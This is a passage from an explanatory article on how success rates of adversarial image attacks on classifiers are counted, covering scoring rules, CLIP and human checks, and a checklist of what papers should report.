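Hu and colleagues also lack an original photograph, but the harmless picture that their program makes alongside each adversarial one lets them deal with ordinary mistakes directly. They count only the pairs in which the classifier labels the harmless picture correctly:

$$\text{relative success rate} = \frac{\text{pairs with the harmless picture right and the adversarial one wrong}}{\text{pairs with the harmless picture right}}.$$

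The definition matters most for the three-dimensional objects, which Hu and colleagues showed to a classifier as videos of the object rotating. The classifier was wrong about 97.2% of the adversarial objects, but it was also wrong about 78.5% of the harmless ones, an error rate that Hu and colleagues attribute to the immaturity of three-dimensional generators. The relative success rate, which counts only the 21.5% of objects that the classifier recognised before the attack, was 92.2%. The attack therefore turned a right answer into a wrong one for only about 20% of all objects.

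These percentages are all correct. The 92.2% measures how well the attack works on recognisable objects, and the 20% measures how often the whole procedure produces a clear demonstration. Reported alone, the 97.2% would count many failures of the generator or the classifier as successes of the attack.

Hu and colleagues report results under two rules for which labels count as wrong. Under the fine rule, any label other than the requested one is an error. Under the broad WordNet rule, an attack on a canoe image succeeds only if the classifier labels it as something other than a boat. The table gives relative success rates for attacks made with ResNet-50, averaged over six classifiers.

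| Attack | Fine labels | Broad classes |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 62.0% | 47.9% |
| SD-NAE | 47.4% | 31.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 41.5% | 22.8% |
| VENOM | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| AdvDiff | 4.9% | 1.8% |

VENOM ranks fourth under the fine rule and second under the broad one. Hu and colleagues generated new images for the broad task, with different prompts and a different goal, so the 14.1-point difference can't be read as the share of their fine-label successes that were confusions between similar things. Changing the scoring rule could also raise or lower a relative rate. The broad rule counts fewer adversarial pictures as errors, but it also counts more harmless pictures as correct, which adds pairs that the fine rule leaves out. Scoring one set of images under both rules would have isolated the effect of the scoring rule.

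Neither rule establishes that the picture shows a canoe. Hu and colleagues rely on the harmless partner for this instead of CLIP, which an attacked image might fool. In one experiment, they made images that led one CLIP network to choose wrongly among a police car, an ambulance, a taxi and a school bus. The attack had a relative success rate of 97.5% on that network and between 27.8% and 62.5% on five other CLIP networks. Checking images with CLIP might therefore mean rejecting a good picture of an ambulance because the attack worked.

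Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues measured the CLIP similarity between each attacked picture and its original. NCF had the highest average of the six attacks, at 0.873, but annotators accepted only 18.59% of its pictures as the same item. The conservative concept-based attack averaged 0.828, and annotators accepted 96.54% of its pictures. The annotators' instructions about colour counted against NCF, and a new pose lowers a picture's similarity to the original photograph. Even so, a rule based on average CLIP similarity would have ranked the attacks in mostly the wrong order.

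A score on a continuous scale also needs a cut-off for success. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack on a multimodal model as successful if a language model rates the similarity of two image descriptions above 0.5. It reports a 77.2% success rate on GPT-5.4, but the average rating is only 0.65, so a stricter cut-off could lower the success rate considerably.

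### What other rules remove from the count

Bartoldson and colleagues' classifier fails on 26.3% of the 10,000 test pictures, or 19.0% if the 727 attacked images that failed their relabelling are not counted as failures. GPT-4 cast one of the four votes on each image, so the relabelling wasn't entirely human.

The correction also cannot raise the classifier's error rate, only lower it, because the team relabelled only the images on which the classifier had failed. They did not relabel the 7,371 images on which it still gave the original label. If the attack had changed what some of those images showed, the classifier's answers for them would be wrong. This happened in *Fundamental Tradeoffs*, where classifiers kept their answers after the handwritten digits had changed.

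Brown and colleagues' bird-or-bicycle contest excluded more cases, because it required unanimous judges and a confident wrong answer from the model, which ruled out ambiguous images and hesitant mistakes. Unanimity is harder to reach than a majority, so a rate based on unanimous votes can't be compared with one based on majorities, even for the same images and judges. If each of five judges has an independent 90% chance of recognising the bird, all five will recognise it only 59% of the time, while a majority will do so 99% of the time.

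The contest, however, accepted ordinary mistakes. An unaltered photograph of a bird would have counted if the model had confidently called it a bicycle. This rule suits a contest that tests whether a model makes any confident mistakes, but success under it would not show that one attack method is better than another.

Wrong labels in the original collection can also distort the count. If a photograph of a wolf is labeled "husky" and the classifier answers "wolf", the program that compares them will record a mistake even though the classifier is right. Researchers usually avoid this by starting only from photographs where the classifier's answer matches the label, but the classifier may have learned the same error. If it answers "husky" before the attack and "wolf" after it, the program will record a successful attack even though the attack corrected the classifier's answer.

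Asking people to label the originals would remove such photographs, but also many that are merely difficult. The remaining set would be easier for people, and probably for classifiers, than the full collection. *SCOOTER* uses only photographs of a single listed object, which has a similar effect. These exclusions make each success more trustworthy, but the attack rate then applies to a narrower range of images.

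### What a paper needs to report

A reader can interpret an attack success rate if the paper gives the following facts:

- How many original images or objects the researchers started with, which they excluded, and whether people agreed with the original labels.
- Which answers counted as wrong: any other label, a label outside a broader class, or one chosen label. If the rule used a ranking or a score, the paper should give results for more than one cut-off.
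- How many candidates the program made for each original, how it chose among them, and what happened to the failures.
- What the human raters saw, for how long, what question they answered, how the researchers combined their votes, and what score guessing would give.
- How many of the same images both fooled the model and passed the human check.
- How often the model was wrong on comparable images without an attack.

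The joint count needn't take much work, because people only have to check the images that fooled the model. If 84.5% of attempts fool the model and people accept 70% of a random sample of 200 of those images, the human-checked rate is about 59%, give or take roughly 5 points. This estimate is much more precise than the bounds and requires no more raters than many of the existing studies used.

An invented example shows how much these facts can matter. Researchers start with 1,000 photographs and drop 50 because people disagree about the labels. A program makes ten candidate images for each of the remaining 950, and 30% of the 9,500 candidates fool the model. At least one candidate succeeds for 760 photographs, and the program submits one successful candidate for each. People find that 532 of the submitted images still show the original object. With the attack switched off, the model makes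 a mistake on at least one of ten ordinary candidates for 95 of the photographs.

The researchers could truthfully report a success rate of 100% for the submitted images, 80% for the photographs, 56% after the human check or 30% for the candidates. An attacker who can test images in private would care most about the 56%, and about how far it exceeds the 10% that ordinary mistakes produce before any human check. An attacker with one try would need to know what share of the 9,500 candidates pass both tests, which is at most 30%.
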